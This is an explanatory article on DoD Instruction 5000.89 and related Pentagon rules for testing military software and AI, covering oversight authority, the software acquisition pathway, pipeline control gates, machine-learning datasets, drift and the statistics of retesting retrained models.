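# DoD Instruction 5000.89 and the Continuous Testing of Military Software and AI

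## What is DoD Instruction 5000.89, and who must follow it?

*DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) is the Department of Defense's general rulebook for testing the weapons, equipment and software it acquires. The instruction, titled "Test and Evaluation", took effect on 19 November 2020. It sets out who plans tests, who approves the plans, and which decisions must wait for the results. Since December 2024, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) has governed tests with real users and tests with live weapons, while the 2020 instruction still governs testing during development.

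DoD Instruction 5000.89 is an internal order that binds every part of the Department of Defense, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It reaches contractors through their contracts with the department. A program's test plan informs the request for proposals, and so affects what data, test articles and access a bidder must offer. The services can also add their own rules. For example, *DODI5000.89_DAFI99-103* (2021) supplements the instruction with Department of the Air Force rules for the Air Force and Space Force.

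### Kinds of testing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of test. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Contractors and government testers check whether the system meets its technical requirements and look for faults to fix. For a new radio, they might measure how far the signal carries and how many messages arrive garbled.

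Operational testing checks whether a system works for the people who will use it. Only the government conducts it. Typical users take the system through realistic missions, and evaluators judge whether it is effective (it helps the unit do its job) and suitable (the unit can maintain, supply and operate it). A radio that met every specification on the bench may still fail when an infantry company uses it in the rain while an enemy jams it. Live fire testing measures survivability and lethality. For example, testers fire real munitions at a vehicle loaded for combat, or a new missile at a realistic target.

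Each service assigns its operational tests to an operational test agency, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which is independent of the program office, the team that manages the purchase. Because field events are expensive, the 2020 instruction encourages programs to use integrated testing, in which developmental, operational and live fire evaluators plan an event together and share its data, but each group reaches its own conclusions.

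These categories were developed for hardware. Engineers settle on a design, a factory builds a small first batch, and testers examine that batch before mass production begins. Modern software teams work differently. In agile development, a small team writes working software in short cycles, shows each version to users and adjusts its plans based on their feedback. DevSecOps (development, security and operations) brings the people who write, secure and run the code into a single process, with automated checks at each step from a programmer's change to live use. In continuous delivery, the team always keeps the software ready for release, so a change can go out as soon as it passes the checks. Regression tests make this pace workable. After each change, the team reruns old tests to check whether the change broke something that worked before.

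### Origin and scope

In January 2020 the department reorganised its buying rules into what it calls the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, a set of six routes, or pathways, each meant for a different kind of purchase. The old testing rules sat in two enclosures of a 2015 instruction on the whole acquisition system, number 5000.02T. The Department of Defense cancelled those enclosures and put 5000.89 in their place, with rules for five of the pathways:

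- urgent capability acquisition, for needs that cannot wait, where the Secretary of Defense may put off some testing until after troops have the equipment;
- the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and rapid purchases meant to finish in two to five years;
- major capability acquisition, the traditional route for large and complex systems;
- software acquisition, built on frequent releases;
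- defense business systems, such as those that handle the department's money.

The sixth pathway, for buying services, had no testing rules in 2020, but the 2024 instruction added some. One purchase can also use more than one pathway. For example, an aircraft may follow the major capability pathway while its mission software follows the software pathway. The program's planning documents must then explain how testing continues when the aircraft and software are combined.

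### Two authorities

Michael Kratsios and Robert Behler signed the 2020 instruction. Kratsios was Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whose office makes policy for developmental testing. Behler was Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who sets policy for operational and live fire testing.

Congress created the Director's post in 1983. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, troops had previously received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing, and the rifle failed in combat. The Director's independence is a response to that history. The Director advises the Secretary of Defense, sends reports to both the Pentagon and the defense committees of Congress, and can prevent an operational test from starting by withholding approval of its plan.

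The Under Secretary has less authority, and approves the developmental test plan only for the costliest programs whose main decisions are made by the department's top acquisition official. When a service makes those decisions, the Under Secretary reviews the plan and gives advice. Under the 2020 text, an Under Secretary or service secretary who seriously objects to a developmental plan may brief the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but the briefing does not halt the program.

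### The oversight list

Much of the Director's power depends on the oversight list. Major defense acquisition programs, which Congress defines in statute, join it automatically. The Director may add others that could reach the cost of a major program, that attract strong interest from Congress or the department, or that provide a critical combat capability or a militarily significant change to an existing system. The criteria other than cost matter for software, which can be important but inexpensive.

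For a listed program, the Director approves in writing the operational and live fire parts of the overall test strategy, and then each operational test plan. The 2020 instruction also had the Director decide how many articles the program must buy for operational testing. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 rules, a program submits its final documents at least 30 days before the test or decision they support, unless the parties agree on another timetable. The earlier text set 45 days for the overall strategy and 60 for an operational test plan. Testing may not begin until the Director has approved the plan, the overall strategy and the resources. If the testers cannot carry out the approved plan in full, the Director must agree to the changes.

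The criteria for leaving the list are vaguer. Under the 2020 instruction, the Director was to consider whether the program had finished its tests and reports, and whether development had stabilised with "no significant upgrade activities". Software that is released frequently may never reach that state, so a strict reading would have kept it on the list for as long as anyone maintained it. The oversight paragraph of the 2024 instruction sets no conditions for removal, which leaves the decision to the Director's judgement. POGO reports that the Director's office shortened the list from 251 programs to 152 after deep staff cuts.

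Outsiders now have more trouble finding out which programs are on the oversight list. The list is unclassified, but on 30 July 2026 the Director's office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and links to the oversight lists also became harder to reach. The department called the removal of the reports a security measure. POGO could still open the report files in mid-August and published copies. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation from the Secretary of Defense.

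For programs that are neither major nor on the list, the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction says its principles "should be used as a best practice". It gives no reason, but one may be that the laws behind the Director's approval power cover only major programs and those the Director designates. Each service approves the test strategies for its other programs, and no independent official can reject them.

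Even the 2020 text limits the exemption. Every system on every pathway must go through cybersecurity testing, and any program that exchanges data with an organisation outside its own service needs a certificate of interoperability. The 2024 instruction goes further, because its policy section has no "best practice" clause and requires the department to plan, fund, carry out and report operational and live fire testing for the systems it acquires, listed or not. An unlisted program must therefore do operational testing, but without the Director's approval as a check on its quality.

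### What Congress requires and what the Pentagon has chosen

Some of these rules are required by statute, and the others are policy. The statutes are in Title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces. Congress has renumbered several of the sections since 2020, so some section numbers in 5000.89 no longer match the current code.

| Section today | Number in 5000.89 | Main effect |
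|---|---|---|
| 139 | 139 | Provides for the Director, the Director's advisory role and an annual report; allows the Director to designate programs for oversight |
| 4171 | 2399 | Requires the Director's approval of operational test plans, and a report to Congress before full-rate production; limits the contractor's part in the test |
| 4172 | 2366 | Requires live fire testing, and a report on it, for covered systems, munitions, missiles and improvements to them |
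| 4201 | 2430 | Defines a major defense acquisition program |

Section 4171 has the most force in practice. A major program cannot move from its first small production run to full production until the Director has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. The evaluation may not be based only on computer modelling, simulation and program documents. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have when the system is used in combat.

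The deadlines, the tailoring of tests to each pathway and most of the planning documents are policy rather than statute. So is the detailed procedure for cybersecurity testing, which the Director set partly by memorandum. A Secretary of Defense can change these rules with a signature. GAO describes a May 2025 memorandum in which the Secretary told the Director's office to drop any function that statute does not require, and a November 2025 memorandum that called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. The statutory gate is at full-rate production, which means little for software that a team can copy at no cost and revise every month. Continually updated programs therefore depend more than ships or missiles do on rules that the Pentagon can change by itself.

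### The master plan and the decision support key

The central planning document is the test and evaluation master plan, or TEMP. The 2020 instruction defines it as a signed agreement among the program manager, the developmental and operational testers, the service's leadership, the official who decides the program's future, the Director and the Under Secretary. A working group that includes users, engineers and intelligence staff drafts it under the program's chief developmental tester. The TEMP records the objectives and measures of each test phase, the conditions for starting and finishing it, the schedule, the data testers must collect, and the money and facilities they need. Some pathways allow a shorter test strategy instead.

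The plan includes a table called the integrated decision support key. The program manager builds it by working out what people already know about the system, what they still need to know, and when they need to know it. The developmental tester then links technical requirements to decisions and data, the operational tester links questions about the mission to decisions and data, and together they look for test events that can serve both purposes. The instruction defines the key but gives no worked example, so the two rows below are an invented illustration for a tool that picks out vehicles in drone video.

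| Decision | Question to settle first | Data needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the tool to one trial unit | Does it detect vehicles accurately enough to be worth trying? | Missed vehicles and false alarms, by terrain and weather | Developmental test on recorded video |
| Give it to every unit | Do analysts find targets sooner, and with fewer mistakes, when they use it? | Search times, analysts' errors, breakdowns, effects of a simulated cyberattack | Operational test with a typical unit, plus accuracy data from the earlier test |

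Evaluators can reuse the earlier accuracy data in the last cell only if they know which version of the tool produced them and under what conditions. The instruction calls this record the "pedigree of data". If the developers have since changed the software, the old figures may not describe the current version. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction keeps the key and requires testers to have a process for reviewing data they have already accepted, in case later changes to hardware or software have affected those data.

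### What remains in force

Douglas Schmidt, then Director, approved DoD Instruction 5000.98, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It supersedes the information on operational and live fire testing in 5000.89, but it does not cancel the older instruction or list the paragraphs it replaces. The published 2020 text still contains the old wording, so readers have to work out which parts still apply. The section on developmental testing and the Under Secretary's powers clearly remain in force, but the section on carrying out operational and live fire tests does not. Several paragraphs, including the one on the software pathway, cover both kinds of testing. Their developmental provisions still apply, but the newer rules replace their operational ones.

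The department issued companion manuals on the same day. *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) governs the operational and live fire content of the master plan, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) covers software, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The public record up to September 2026 shows no revision or cancellation of either of these two instructions or of DoD Instruction 5000.87, the October 2020 document that governs the software pathway. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, showed no changes to any of the three as of June 2026, although the parent instruction on the pathways, 5000.02, changed that April. The Department of Defense's official list of instructions still carried all three on 5 September 2026, with no change recorded. The department also continues to build on the 2020 text of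 5000.89. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, cites the instruction as part of the authority for *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which sets out cyber developmental testing.

That position may change. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the Under Secretary planned to revise the testing policies with the Director by the end of the year, and the department expected to finish updating its policies for the individual pathways by January 2028.

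## How is software tested when it is released in small, frequent updates?

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to create a faster route for buying software. The resulting rules are in DoD Instruction 5000.87, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). They cover custom software written for the department, not products it buys ready-made.

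The pathway began as one option among several. A later memorandum from Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made it the preferred pathway for all software development in business and weapon programs, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*. In September 2026, the department's chief information officer issued a further instruction meant to accelerate mission software, according to *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* (Vance, 2026).

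### The software acquisition pathway

A program starts in a planning phase. The operational community drafts a capability needs statement, which sets out what the software must do, ideally in order of priority. The program also prepares an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The program manager and the sponsor, the organisation that represents the users, write a user agreement that commits operational units to provide people throughout development. Without this agreement, testers may have nobody to take part in a realistic trial. Once all five documents are approved, the program's decision authority, usually the service's acquisition executive or a delegate, can authorise the execution phase.

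In the execution phase, developers build, test and deliver the software in short cycles. They start with a minimum viable product, an early version for users to react to. If that version is not good enough for real operations, the team continues to a minimum viable capability release, the first version fit for use in the field. Defects, new threats and user feedback go into a backlog, a prioritised list from which the team picks its next work.

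The pathway has two branches. One, the applications path, is for software that runs on commercial hardware or in the cloud. A program on this path must put its first usable release into operation within one year of first obligating money for development, and that year must include "appropriate operational test". New capabilities must then follow at least annually, and security fixes can go out between releases. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the one-year limit can be "extremely challenging" and suggests that a program unable to meet it consider another pathway, or at least keep its first release small.

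The embedded path is for software inside weapons and other military hardware. The software team has to match the schedule of the host system, such as an aircraft or vehicle. Until the host system enters service, the team delivers new versions at least annually to a realistic test environment. After that, it must deliver them to operations every year.

Once the software is in use, continuous runtime monitoring reports on its performance, security and anomalies. DoD Instruction 5000.87 also treats these reports as a source of data for operational testing. At least once a year, the sponsor and users carry out a value assessment to judge whether the improvements arrived in time and were worth the money. Test results inform that judgement but do not settle it, because an application could pass every test and still be a poor investment if it solves a problem its users no longer have.

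### What goes into the test strategy

Programs on the pathway do not have to use the department's traditional process for setting requirements. Testers therefore often work from features and "user stories", short descriptions of what a user wants to do, and have to turn them into something measurable. The test strategy explains how. Paragraph 4.5 of DoD Instruction 5000.89 lists six things it should contain:

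- the test platforms and infrastructure, including automated tools and plans to accredit them;
- the estimated cost of developmental, operational and live fire testing;
- the material the contractor must supply, such as source code and test scripts, with any relevant dates;
- the performance requirements, including non-functional ones such as response time, and the metrics for checking them;
- the independent organisations involved, their roles, and agreements on how they will join the work early;
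- the way automated tests, tools and telemetry (data that the running software sends back) will support the product throughout its life.

Programs can easily overlook the contractor's test material, which is hard to obtain later. If the contract does not give the government the test scripts, government testers cannot rerun the contractor's tests or check what they cover. DoD Instruction 5000.87 therefore directs programs to negotiate, as far as practicable, for regular delivery of source code, automation scripts and test results.

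The strategy for embedded software must include the same six items and at least two more. It must explain how testers will test the software on the hardware it will run on, using simulations, digital twins (computer models that exchange data with a real system) and a production-representative system. A flight-control update, for instance, might pass every test on a desktop computer but respond too slowly on the aircraft's own processor. The strategy must also identify any safety-critical risks and how to manage them.

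Paragraph 4.5 encourages program managers to automate and combine developmental and operational tests wherever feasible. Automated tests should cover small units of code, the interfaces between programs, and how the parts behave when joined. As far as possible, they should also support user acceptance and help judge whether the software benefits the mission.

The test tools themselves matter, since a faulty tool could pass faulty software release after release. Under DoD Instruction 5000.89 (2020), an operational test agency should accredit automated testing and security tools as "fit for purpose", a phrase the instruction does not define. One sensible check would be to run a tool on software with known faults and count how many it finds. DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires the agency to independently verify, validate and accredit automated test capabilities, but only those that supply data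 for operational evaluations. Neither instruction specifies when the agency must repeat this work after a tool update.

### Control gates

DoD Manual 5000.96 sets out the detailed procedure. Software moves through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that turns code into a working release. A software factory is an organisation's set of pipelines, with their tools and environments. Software must pass mandatory checks, called control gates, to move from one stage to the next. Each gate has criteria for moving on and may be fully automatic or need a human decision.

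The manual's main table lists the baseline tests for each stage, the organisations that conduct and support them, and the decision that follows. Regression tests appear at three stages: when developers build the software, when testers examine the assembled system, and when the team prepares it for delivery. Repeating them is useful because the software moves to a different environment each time, and a feature that worked on the developers' machines may fail there.

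Who runs many of the tests depends on who owns the software factory. If a contractor owns it, the contractor does most of the testing before delivery, with support from operational testers. In a government factory, an integrated government team takes over much of that work. Both kinds of factory must send test results to a secure shared repository in near real time. The factory itself must also be tested against realistic threats, because an intruder in the pipeline could tamper with every later release.

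The rules are less consistent about who makes the decisions. One paragraph of the manual puts the product owner, the member who sets the team's priorities, in charge of the later gates, including deployment. Another describes deployment to users as the program manager's decision. The Department of Defense's guidebook adds that senior officials will make the release and deployment decisions on some programs, depending on risk. The test strategy therefore has to state who decides at each gate and what criteria they will apply.

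### A hypothetical release

Suppose a contractor develops a mission-planning application for helicopter crews in its own software factory. The program is on the applications path and on the Director's oversight list. Its developers work in two-week iterations, and users receive a release every three months. The next release adds a feature that redraws a route when intelligence reports a new air-defence site. The application and its faults are invented, but the testers and gates follow the manual's table.

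| Gate | Who tests or prepares | Data passed on | A problem that would stop or reverse the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to code | Program manager, with the test working group and intelligence staff | Definition of "done", threat model, mission risk assessment, test plans | Nobody has defined a safe route in measurable terms |
| Ready to test | Contractor's developers | Unit and regression results, security scans, list of software components | A regression test shows that the new code has corrupted the fuel calculation |
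| Release to pre-production | Contractor's testers; operational testers run an operational assessment | Results for interfaces, integration, security and early usability | The application misreads coordinates from the intelligence feed |
| Release to production | Contractor's testers and users; operational testers check survivability | Load-test results, user acceptance, remaining vulnerabilities | The application stalls when hundreds of crews plan at once |
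| Deploy to users | Operational test agency; Joint Interoperability Test Command | Findings on effectiveness, suitability and survivability; interoperability certificate | Crews fail to notice that the route has changed |
| In use | Operators monitor; program manager and users assess value | Performance logs, help-desk reports, value assessment | Crashes in service lead operators to restore the previous version |

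By the time software reaches the deployment gate, the operational test agency has months of data on its code, interfaces and load. The agency can then concentrate on questions it can't answer from those data, such as whether tired crews notice a changed route while an enemy disrupts their communications. If a third of the crews failed to notice the change, the feature could send a helicopter into danger even though the code worked as intended and passed every automated test.

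The agency would report the problem, and the program manager should hold the release. The developers would redesign the warning and rerun the regression tests, and the agency would repeat the trial with crews. But the agency's findings only inform the release decision unless the test strategy gives the agency a larger role. A manager with authority over the release could accept the risk and deploy. The manager has less discretion over the interoperability certificate, because DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires it before a program fields a new capability or an upgrade to an existing one.

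If a fault appears only after deployment, the operators need to roll the software back to an earlier version. This can be difficult if, for example, crews have already saved plans in a new file format that the old version cannot open. Under the manual, developmental testers carry out the rollback procedure during development, and the operational test agency checks it again under realistic conditions. The agency also checks backups and failover, the switch to a standby system when the main one stops working.

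### Test timetables

The older rules were designed for testers who had much more time. For programs on the oversight list, the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction required the lead test organisation to brief the Director on its test concept at least 180 calendar days before an operational test. The plan itself was due 60 days before the test. A team working in two-week iterations completes about thirteen of them in 180 days and about four in 60, so testers would have had to describe a test of software that was mostly unwritten.

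The 180 days also take up nearly half of the year allowed for a first release. A program scheduled to start its operational test on day 330 would have had to give the Director a briefing by day 150 and a plan by day 270. From the start of the test, it would have had five weeks to finish testing, fix any faults and deploy.

Two things reduce the conflict. First, most iterations are not released, but go only to an internal environment for integration or testing. Second, the 2020 instruction allowed both timetables to change "to support agile acquisition", but only "with mutual consent between the DOT&E, OTA, and program office" (the Director's office, the operational test agency and the program). A program that could not persuade the Director therefore had to keep the standard dates.

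DoD Instruction 5000.98 now requires the test concept early enough to support planning, but sets no fixed number of days. It does set a 30-day deadline for the final plan, which is about two iterations, so the plan in the example above would be due on day 300.

DoD Manual 5000.96 also lets test organisations write one plan for each type of test and reuse it in every iteration, or write a single integrated plan for each release. The test strategy sets out how often tests take place and how plans are approved. If the strategy provided for it, a reusable plan might let the Director approve a listed program's test method once instead of conducting a new review for every update.

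The newer instruction, 5000.98, is less clear about how thorough the first operational test must be. An operational assessment gives a preliminary judgement and can use software that is not yet ready for fielding. Initial operational test and evaluation is the full test, with trained users and a system representative of what the department will field. One part of the instruction requires the full test for fielding decisions on the software pathway and forbids substituting an assessment. Another part allows either one to support a minimum viable capability release, depending on how critical the new capability is to the mission. The operational test agency chooses between them, and the Director approves the choice for listed programs.

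The two passages can be reconciled if an assessment supports a limited early release and the full test follows before wider fielding. But the instruction does not state that sequence, and continually updated software may have no clear point when limited use ends. Later changes need follow-on tests, which are meant to be "more dynamic" for fast-changing software, but the instruction sets no interval between them.

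### Oversight of programs that are not "major"

Under DoD Instruction 5000.87, the department does not treat a program on the software pathway as a major defense acquisition program, even if it costs enough to qualify. The exemption comes from the act of Congress that led to the pathway. Software teams therefore avoid the procedures built for ships and aircraft, and a high price does not automatically put a program on the oversight list.

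The Director can still choose to add the program, using the separate designation power described earlier. Under the 2020 testing instruction, the Director treats a designated program as a major one for operational and live fire oversight, "but not for any other purpose". If the Director lists an expensive planning application, it therefore needs the Director's approval of its test strategy, test funding and operational test plans, but it can still avoid the other major-program rules.

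### Why automated tests and an authority to operate are not enough

An automated test compares the software's behaviour with a written expectation. It can run thousands of times a day and will catch many mistakes that a person would miss. But it cannot reveal that the expectation was wrong, and in a contractor's factory the company that wrote the code may also have written the test. In the helicopter example, a script could confirm that the warning appeared on the screen, but not that crews would notice it.

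Operational testers look at the whole system instead, including its users, maintainers and cyber defenders. DoD Manual 5000.96 lets them reuse pipeline data, but they must run independent tests when those data are insufficient to judge how the software performs in realistic conditions. The test strategy must also provide for testing every release with suitable mission scenarios. Part of this work is hard to automate, and the Department of Defense's guidebook, which otherwise promotes automation, advises teams to include manual cyber testing in every phase.

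An authority to operate is a formal decision that the security risk of running a system on military networks is acceptable. According to the same guidebook, obtaining one is typically the longest step in developing and deploying software in many parts of the department. Programs therefore seek a continuous authority to operate, which lets an organisation that monitors the risk keep releasing software without a new authorisation for each change. To qualify, the system must already have an ordinary authority to operate, and the organisation must show that it can monitor security, defend itself actively and protect its software supply chain.

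An authority to operate does not establish that a unit can complete its mission during an attack. DoD Instruction 5000.89 calls it "necessary but not sufficient" for assessing cybersecurity and sets out two further assessments by operational test agencies. In the first, testers work with the program to find weaknesses. In the second, they attack the system as an adversary would, so that evaluators can see which parts of the mission fail and how well the defenders respond. The 2024 manual keeps the distinction, and its procedures apply even to a program with a continuous authority to operate.

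Staffing is the weak point in testing frequent releases. Operational test agencies are supposed to observe the tests in the pipeline, including those for versions that will never reach users, so that they know which results to trust and which gaps to fill. DoD Instruction 5000.98 requires this only "as resources allow". An agency without enough staff must still judge the release, but it will know less about the automated results and will have to gather more of its own evidence in the remaining time.

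## How are machine-learning components tested, and when must they be tested again?

*DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning." A program that buys a machine-learning model has to adapt the instruction's rules for ordinary software and combine them with those in DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

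A machine-learning model's behaviour comes mainly from data. Developers give it many examples, such as images labelled "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and a training process adjusts its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels well enough. Retraining repeats or continues this process, usually with new data.

### Which software rules still work

Much of the software pathway also applies to machine-learning components. A pipeline can run automated checks on a new model and hold it at a control gate, and runtime monitoring can continue after release. Testers still need to know which version produced each result.

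The 2020 list of contractor material needs additions because a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, its parameters and the settings used in training. Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations work with the program manager to include access to all of these in the contract.

Regression testing carries over less well to machine-learning components. When programmers change ordinary software, they can often trace which functions the change might affect. Retraining can alter all of a model's parameters at once, so adding desert images might improve its performance in deserts but worsen it in forests. Even two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and the manual requires test plans to account for this variation.

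The result of any one test case also means less. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) reports on research that the Director's office sponsored. The team's literature review found that practitioners judge a model by its overall score on a set of cases. It also found that the usual measures of test coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests run, do not apply to models. Researchers have proposed substitutes, but the team considers this work immature.

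Testers also struggle to generalise from the cases they have tried. An aircraft tester can measure performance at several speeds and estimate it at the speeds in between, because physics predicts where it will change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that most machine learning has no comparable theory. A tiny change in the input may sharply change the output, so standard test designs "tend to overestimate the predictability" of these systems. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next test.

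### Four datasets

Manual 5000.101 divides a model's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, and testers on request | Teach the model; never used to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Developers, and testers on request | Check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Find the capabilities and limits of the trained model |
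| Independent test | Testers only | Judge operational performance, including in conditions missing from the training data |

The first three sets may all come from the same source, and so share its flaws. If every training image of an enemy truck came from one summer exercise, for example, the model might learn to associate trucks with dry grass, and test images from the same exercise would not reveal the mistake. The independent test dataset must therefore share no items with the others and must include examples unlike those used in training. It may contain synthetic data, but if the same simulator produced both the training and the test images, its errors could go undetected. The manual requires test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

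The program manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. The manual is inconsistent about sharing that data. Under one paragraph, developers and testers share the test dataset, but under another, test organisations are to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The second paragraph makes sense only if it refers to the independent test dataset.

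The test strategy must also include data cards and model cards. A data card describes where the data came from and how people collected, labelled and processed them. A model card describes the model's intended uses, measured performance and known limits. For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, the data card might show that only 2% of the training images contain fog, so testers would know to collect more foggy scenes. Because the development team writes the cards, testers should use them to decide what to investigate, not as independent evidence.

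### From the model to the people who use it

The manual allows testers to test the model alone but requires them to test it inside the complete system. A model that works well on a developer's computer may do worse on the drone. Engineers may compress the model or convert it to another format to fit it onto a smaller processor. Freeman and Kerr note that either step can slow the model or change its answers, and that testers struggle to tell acceptable differences from critical errors.

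The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025). A model could find more vehicles but produce so many false alarms that analysts start to ignore it.

Under Manual 5000.101, operational testers evaluate the human-machine team. They measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They also check whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Retraining the model can make what users have learned about it out of date. If the old version was dependable in fog and the new one is not, experienced analysts may take the longest to stop trusting it in fog.

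Live fire testing of these systems must cover attacks on the model as well as physical damage. The attacks tested must include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and evasion, in which an attacker alters the model's input to cause an error.

### What triggers a new test

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example when a camera ages, the seasons change, or an enemy paints its vehicles a different colour. The manual requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift", but it doesn't define drift or specify how to measure it.

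A monitor can compare incoming images with the training data and raise an alert when they start to differ. Measuring the model's errors is harder, because someone has to determine the right answers. In combat, people might never learn about a vehicle the model missed, so a program would probably need people to check a sample of the video.

When performance becomes a problem, operators may need to disengage the system, switch to a safer mode or return to an earlier version. The manual requires test organisations to support these capabilities. Returning to an earlier version is a good remedy for a bad update, but it may not help with drift, because that version was trained on data from even older conditions.

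The program manager sets the criteria that trigger new operational testing, live fire testing and reports after fielding. The test strategy must also list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate and include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Each test plan must state when and how often developers train the model, and what regression tests and validation follow.

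The manual sets no numerical thresholds for minimum accuracy, maximum drift or the number of updates before a full retest is due. Universal thresholds would be hard to justify, since an error that is harmless in a parts-ordering tool could kill people in a targeting system. But the program manager who decides what triggers a retest is also responsible for delivering updates on time, and so has a reason to set loose triggers. The Director can reject a strategy with weak criteria, but only for programs on the oversight list.

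A program might usefully require a new test with users whenever recall (the share of real targets that the model finds) falls by more than three percentage points in any type of weather, the program adds a sensor, or the drone moves to a new region. These figures and conditions are invented to show how specific the criteria could be.

### How an average can hide a failure

Another invented example shows why the triggers should cover separate conditions. A test dataset contains 1,000 real vehicles, 900 in clear air and 100 in fog. Developers retrain the model and run the old and new versions on the same images.

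| Condition | Real targets | Found by old version | Found by new version | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900 | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) | Up 4 points |
| Fog | 100 | 85 (85%) | 60 (60%) | Down 25 points |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) | 906 (90.6%) | Up 1.1 points |

The new version misses 40 of the 100 vehicles in fog, up from 15. It would still pass a rule that overall recall must not fall, because nine in ten test targets are in clear air and dominate the average.

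The result also depends on the weather where the unit operates. If fog surrounds a share *f* of the targets, overall recall changes by 4(1 − *f*) − 25*f* percentage points. The change is zero when *f* is 4/29, or about 14%. Above that share, the supposedly better version would find fewer vehicles than the old one. If fog surrounded 30% of targets, recall would drop from 88.5% to 83.8%.

The overall gain is weak evidence of improvement, because at least 61 targets changed from missed to found or the reverse, and a net gain of 11 among 61 changes could easily arise by chance. The loss of 25 out of 100 in fog is much too large to be due to chance. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so testers also need to check precision, the share of the model's detections that are real targets.

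Testers still have to know which conditions to separate. Freeman and Kerr describe one method, which is to leave a condition out of the training data and see whether performance suffers. Their team trained 31 small models to find objects in RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images, and withheld one condition from each, such as a season or a type of landscape. Leaving out an image resolution, a landscape type or a time of day significantly affected all three performance measures. Season significantly affected only recall, and a randomly generated control factor had no significant effect. A program could use this method to choose its test categories, but the number of models grows too large when testers also study combinations, such as fog at night.

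### The cost of testing every version

Suppose a program wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails in fewer than 1% of trials. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the model would have a 99% chance of passing each trial and a chance of 0.99^n of passing *n* trials in a row. Testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

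The program therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the program needs 473 trials in total, with no further failure. With an update every two weeks, or 26 a year, the program would need 26 × 299 = 7,774 trials a year if no earlier evidence counted. It would need twice as many to support the same claim separately for clear air and fog.

These trials must be independent and represent real use. Three hundred frames of one truck in one video do not count as 300 trials, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause an error in the next.

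The test is also hard for good models to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If it failed any trial, the program would have to run more trials or reject a model that meets the requirement.

Few programs could run thousands of field trials a year. According to Freeman and Kerr, facilities that test electronic warfare systems are already full all year and have little time for more tests when a system changes. Testing on recorded data is much faster, since a computer can run a new model on thousands of stored images overnight. But recordings cover only the conditions already filmed, and they cannot show how analysts will react to the new version.

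### When earlier evidence still counts

If developers change only the screen layout, the earlier accuracy results should still apply, but testers would need to check the new layout with users. If developers retrain the model, the old accuracy results describe the previous version. Tests of the camera or radio can remain valid in both cases. The manual requires test plans to track versions of the data and model, and to relate changes in performance to earlier testing. It gives no formula for deciding how much weight to give an old result.

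Freeman and Kerr propose Bayesian statistics for this. An evaluator starts with a "prior", a range of plausible failure rates based on earlier tests, and updates it with new results. If the system or its environment has changed, the evaluator gives the old evidence less weight.

For example, suppose the previous version passed 299 trials without a failure. An evaluator who gave those trials full weight would need no new ones. At half weight, about 150 new trials without a failure would be enough, and at zero weight the evaluator would need 299 new ones. Giving the old trials full weight assumes that retraining did no harm, but the test is meant to check that, and the fog example shows that the assumption can be badly wrong.

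The weight is a judgement, and the result can depend heavily on it. Freeman and Kerr's team compared several Bayesian ways of combining developmental and operational data on the reliability of the Stryker, an armoured vehicle. They found that combining the data helped but required careful, justifiable assumptions. A retrained model probably calls for more caution than a Stryker, which stays much the same from one test to the next. One reasonable approach is to start with a low weight and raise it only if the old and new versions perform alike in every important condition.

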